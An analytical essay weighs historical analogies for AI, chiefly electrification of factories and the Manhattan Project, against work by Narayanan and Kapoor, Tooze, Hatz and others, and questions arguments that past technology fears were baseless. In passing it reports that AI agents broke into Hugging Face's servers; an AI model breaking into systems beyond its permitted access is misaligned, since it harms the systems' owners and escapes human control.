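The best-known case for comparing AI to electricity is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that may soon become superintelligent. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they reduce their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain separates a more capable model from a change in society, and that benefits and dangers arise when people put AI to use, not when a company develops it.

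*AI as Normal Technology* divides the chain into four stages. The AI examples here come from Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title.

| Stage | AI | Electricity in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Practical generators and motors |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Motors and power that a factory could buy |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | One big motor in place of the steam engine |
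| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | New buildings, with a motor on every machine |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long metal shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, and the shaft kept turning even when only one machine was working. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors put a large one where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little.

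The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, house them in cheaper single-storey buildings and switch off the ones they weren't using. *On the Dynamo and Email*, which summarises a classic paper by the economist Paul David, points out that this arrangement looks obvious today but took decades to arrive. In 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share rose to about half by 1919 and over three-quarters by 1929. Factory productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison opened his power station.

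David's explanation is mostly about money and know-how. The old factories still worked, so tearing them down for a better layout made no sense. Fast-growing industries electrified first because they were building new plants anyway. Power was also expensive until the generating stations grew, and architects and managers had to learn how to design for it.

The electricity comparison only partly applies to AI. An insurance company can use a language model through its existing computers and internet connection, without needing a new building. But it still has to decide who checks the model's work, who is liable for mistakes and what the staff should do instead. The comparison is therefore a good reason to expect a delay between what AI can do and what it changes, but not to expect one of 40 years. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) writes that the early productivity gains from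 computers were faster and larger than those from steam, and that he expects AI's to arrive faster than those of earlier technologies of its kind.

### How fast AI is spreading

By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers had reached only about 20% after three years. But a computer cost far more than a free chatbot, and the number of users says little about how much they use it. Narayanan's slides add that generative AI was in use for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A rough calculation turns this into an effect on the economy:

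gain in output per hour ≈ share of hours with AI × share of time saved

If AI saved a quarter of the time whenever people used it, the gain would be between 0.1% and 0.9%. A gain that size would be useful but far from revolutionary, and it is consistent with the headline figure of 40%.

A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Netflix, Spotify, Facebook or Instagram. Narayanan and Kapoor call it perhaps the most misleading piece of evidence for rapid adoption. Netflix started with a small catalogue and charged a subscription, Spotify required an invitation, and a social network isn't much use until your friends have joined. People can also try a chatbot within two months, but reorganising an office around one takes longer.

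They are less convincing when they say that ChatGPT's growth then slowed sharply, reaching 200 million users a year later. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024, but it was reporting about 700 million by the time their guide came out in September 2025.

A company can give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but it can't make them use it. Narayanan and Kapoor sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion", and their better evidence for it comes from how people use AI. For almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

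This may also explain why AI seems to be spreading faster than it is. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer and a connection, and many practised at work or at a friend's house first. With AI, everyone has to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor at first attributed the feeling of speed to bias, but now think it comes from this real difference.

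By mid-2026 the American economy still looked ordinary. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT's debut, growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and pay and employment were rising for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. In September the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, back from several weeks' holiday, said it would have been easy not to think about AI at all while he was away. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) accepts that the Industrial Revolution is a fair comparison for the scale of the technology, but says that it misses how few tangible new goods AI has given most people. In November Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, described the way people were adopting generative AI as so normal that it was boring.

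These observations fit the comparison with electricity, but they hardly favour it over more dramatic ones, because a quiet start is about equally likely in either case. American statistics would have shown nothing unusual three and a half years after Edison opened his power station, and they would also show nothing unusual at that stage for a technology that was going to transform everything in its sixth year. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that gradual effects don't show AI to be continuous with past technologies.

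Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view, because their claim is about adoption. This is consistent, but it means nobody can use the comparison with electricity to argue that AI's abilities will soon stop improving.

### AI that helps to develop AI

Unlike electricity, AI can help develop better versions of itself. Language models already do some of this work, such as checking training runs at OpenAI. If they eventually do most of it, each model could help build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

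Earlier technologies contributed to their own progress. Steam pumps drained the mines that supplied coal for steam engines, and engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades. But people still had to come up with the ideas, which were often scarce. An AI system that could come up with them would remove a limit on every technology in the table above.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that laws, habits and institutions slow the adoption of AI, and that a better design doesn't change them. Their example is American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

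Suppose, as an illustration, that a new AI ability normally takes two years to develop, one year to turn into products and ten years to change how people work.

| | Development | Products | Adoption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help from AI | 2 years | 1 year | 10 years | 13 years |
| AI makes development ten times as fast | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 11.2 |
| AI also halves the time for products and adoption | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.7 |

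Speeding up research alone saves little time, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. AI would save more if it also shortened adoption, and there is some reason to think it could. A language model can write the software that connects it to a company's old systems and answer the staff's questions, whereas an electric motor could not rewire a factory or teach the workers to use it. But some adoption depends on passing a law or persuading a hospital's insurers, which a language model can't do.

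Some effects also need very little adoption. OpenAI's October release upset mathematics within days, even though mathematicians had not changed how they worked, because the company used its own model on its own computers and published the results. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers did not need wide adoption either. The history of electricity is a poor guide to what one company can do by itself, because Edison's company could not have electrified American industry without the factory owners.

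Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan presented the framework as correct "unless and until" such a break occurs, while arguing that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That position is reasonable, but it means the comparison can describe what happens if AI keeps behaving like earlier technologies, not show that it will.

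### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Gibbons (2026) finds in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison is now everywhere in talk about AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who make this comparison usually imply that AI will be decisive, that the first country to get it will win, and that enough money and talent will produce it on schedule.

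*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by the philosopher Marta Halina and the historian Joseph Martin, lists the differences, as Neustadt and May recommend. It was written in about 2019, so each of its five points needs checking again.

| The Manhattan Project | AI in about 2019, according to Martin and Halina | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists already understood fission | Nobody understood the principles of intelligence | Still true, but models have improved enormously anyway |
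| The goal was clear, and one test showed it had worked | Nobody agreed on what would count as general intelligence | Still true |
| The experts worked together under military control | Experts worked for competing businesses | Still true |
| It cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion today | No single AI project came close | Out of date |
| Fear of a German bomb drove it on | Worries about AI were on a smaller scale | Partly changed, as officials speak of a race with China |

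AI once had less money behind it than the Manhattan Project did, but now it has more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than 13 times the cost of the entire Manhattan Project, though not all of it was for AI.

The first two points are the strongest reasons to doubt that a crash programme for AI would succeed on schedule. In 1942 the remaining problems in building the bomb were hard but specific, such as how to separate two kinds of uranium. Nobody can list the specific problems that remain in building an AI that matches people at everything. People also often mention the bomb to argue that AI could be dangerous, and the differences don't weaken that claim.

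Enthusiasts for an AI race rarely mention that Germany's atomic bomb project turned out to be nowhere near a working weapon (last row). For most of the American project, Germany was hardly competing. The Americans could not have known this, and building the bomb may still have been a sensible precaution.

The atomic bomb also didn't bring the decisive advantage that the comparison implies. Tooze (2026), in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, points out that the first bombs could destroy a city, but it took the hydrogen bomb, in the 1950s, to threaten civilisation. The United States had a monopoly for only four years, and the Soviet Union still tightened its control of Eastern Europe during that time. Leads in AI appear to be even shorter. When Anthropic released its proof that VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI released its own the same day.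 AI companies also give the public access to their models, which no government did with atomic bombs.

Tooze, an economic historian, thinks the main difference between AI and the atomic bomb is who pays. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, but the state was in charge. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and now depends on Wall Street. Cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, but stopping AI might. This is a strong objection to the view that a president could stop or redirect AI as easily as Roosevelt could have stopped the bomb. It is irrelevant to what AI can do, because a model can prove the same theorems whoever pays for it.

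### Whether historical parallels console

*Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) criticizes looking to the past more generally. Tooze argues that people who feel uncertain reach for a historical story with a reassuring ending, in which fascism lost, governments managed the nuclear arms race, or the West won the Cold War. Speakers usually leave the ending unspoken, which he thinks makes it more comforting. The stories are also selective, since people talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. Relying on them keeps people from seeing how new their situation may be.

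This criticism applies well to steam and electricity. Both stories end in a richer world, and the people who tell them today live in it. Olson similarly objected in 2024 that the steam engine gives a rosy picture of AI because its harm to workers is a distant memory. She preferred to compare AI to the internet, whose good and bad effects people can still feel.

But many parallels don't console anyone. Yudkowsky's comparison of the Riemann proof to enriched uranium is meant to frighten, and so is the common comparison between humans facing a superior AI and the Aztecs facing the Spanish. Everyone knows the Aztecs were conquered, but a known ending comforts people only if it is happy, so Tooze's argument applies to the stories people choose rather than to historical comparison in general. He nearly says this himself by limiting his claim to a "chosen repertoire" and to what happens "more often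 than not".

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can inspire confidence or serve as a warning, depending on where the speaker ends the history. The White House ends it with victory in 1945, while the scientists and executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI cited nuclear war as a continuing danger. They have a point, because about 12,000 nuclear warheads still exist.

A comparison that comforts people may still be correct. If AI does spread like electricity, it would be odd to reject the comparison because it is comforting. Tooze also offers no evidence that these parallels have the effect he describes. A framing experiment could test this by mentioning the Manhattan Project to some readers and Hiroshima to others.

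He still uses comparisons himself, and proposes describing AI as a mixture of the nuclear satire *Dr. Strangelove* and two films about financial greed, *Wall Street* and *The Big Short*. Combining several films at least makes it harder to assume that AI will follow one familiar plot to its ending.

### When differences don't matter

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics of such works often point out that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, has countless uses, that inspectors can't detect software the way they can detect uranium, and that AI is being built by companies rather than governments. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that many of the works don't rely on the two technologies being closely similar.

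Some comparisons with the atomic bomb borrow a concept. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which countries are deterred from rushing to build superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their data centres. Whether this would work depends on how vulnerable data centres are and what spies can find out, not on how much a language model resembles a warhead. Other works use history to show that an idea is conceivable. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, so people who propose something equally bold for AI can say that serious statesmen have heard such proposals before. One example is enough for that purpose, even if the technologies are very different.

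A third group looks for warnings, and here Hatz's defence is weaker, because a warning carries over only if the two cases share whatever produced the original outcome. Hatz herself says that such uses of analogy benefit from "some minimal commonality". The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, argues that Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security, so a company that counts on keeping its AI methods secret will probably fail. His argument assumes that AI methods are about as easy to steal as bomb designs were. Evidence that they are much harder to steal would be a real objection, but the fact that AI has many civilian uses would not.

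She also counts it as a benefit when a comparison shows that a nuclear policy would *not* work for AI. For example, an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants would struggle with software, which is easy to hide and changes quickly. That conclusion is useful, but it comes from facts about software, and the comparison only prompted the question.

Hatz's review shows how careful researchers use the comparison, because it includes only works that engage with nuclear history in some detail and make recommendations. Wright used "Manhattan Project 2" as a slogan, not to borrow a concept or look for a warning. Such a slogan is persuasive because it suggests that AI will repeat the project's success. Critics are right to respond by pointing out differences between the two, as long as those differences affect the chance of success.

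### Were past fears of technology wrong?

Many people argue that earlier fears of printing, power looms, trains and electricity were all wrong, so fears of AI are wrong too.

A weaver who feared the machines of the Industrial Revolution in 1810 was right about the rest of his own life, even if his great-grandchildren were better off. In Kishtainy's account, the spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, made yarn cheap, so demand for cloth grew and weavers' wages went up. Then the power loom mechanised weaving. In the 1840s Friedrich Engels found hand-loom weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. The economic historian Robert Allen found that real wages for workers in general stagnated for decades while output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

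A reader commenting at Transformer makes the same point about the monk who distrusted the printing press, which destroyed his way of life. People laugh at him now because they judge the press by what it did for everybody else.

Memory also selects the cases. The fear that train passengers would suffocate makes a good story because it was silly. In 1925 public-health experts warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison people in cities. They were right, but nobody tells that story as an example of fear of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that experts have issued 100 serious warnings about new technologies and that 30 came true. If people remember 35 of the 70 false alarms but only 5 of the 30 accurate warnings, then

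remembered success rate = 5 / (5 + 35) = 12.5%

when the real rate is 30%. The same bias works in reverse for anyone who collects only disasters. Past *hopes* have a mixed record too. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that electricity might become too cheap to meter, and a person who dismisses fears of AI because old fears failed should treat promises about AI the same way.

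Makrehchi (2025) makes a more scholarly version of the argument in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. He lists seven great changes, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed such shocks, although he still thinks AI carries a small risk of something far worse. This history looks reassuring partly because survivors wrote it. His list includes the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europeans, and the exchange of crops, animals and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages. European states and markets absorbed that exchange, but the Aztec state did not, and most of the native population of the Americas died.

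Seven cases would also be too few, even if all of them had ended well. Suppose each great change carried a 35% chance of a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. The chance of getting through seven in a row would be

0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, a clean record of seven can't rule out a risk as high as roughly a third. This doesn't mean that the risk is anywhere near that high. It means that the record is too short to tell, and that the answer has to come from what AI systems can do and how people use them.

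People also prevented some of the harms they feared. Early electric wiring started fires and killed people, so insurers and engineers introduced fuses, insulation and wiring codes. When Sam Altman again compared AI to electricity in September 2026, the South African columnist Jennie Ridyard replied that electricity comes with many regulations and safety rules (*Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, 2026).
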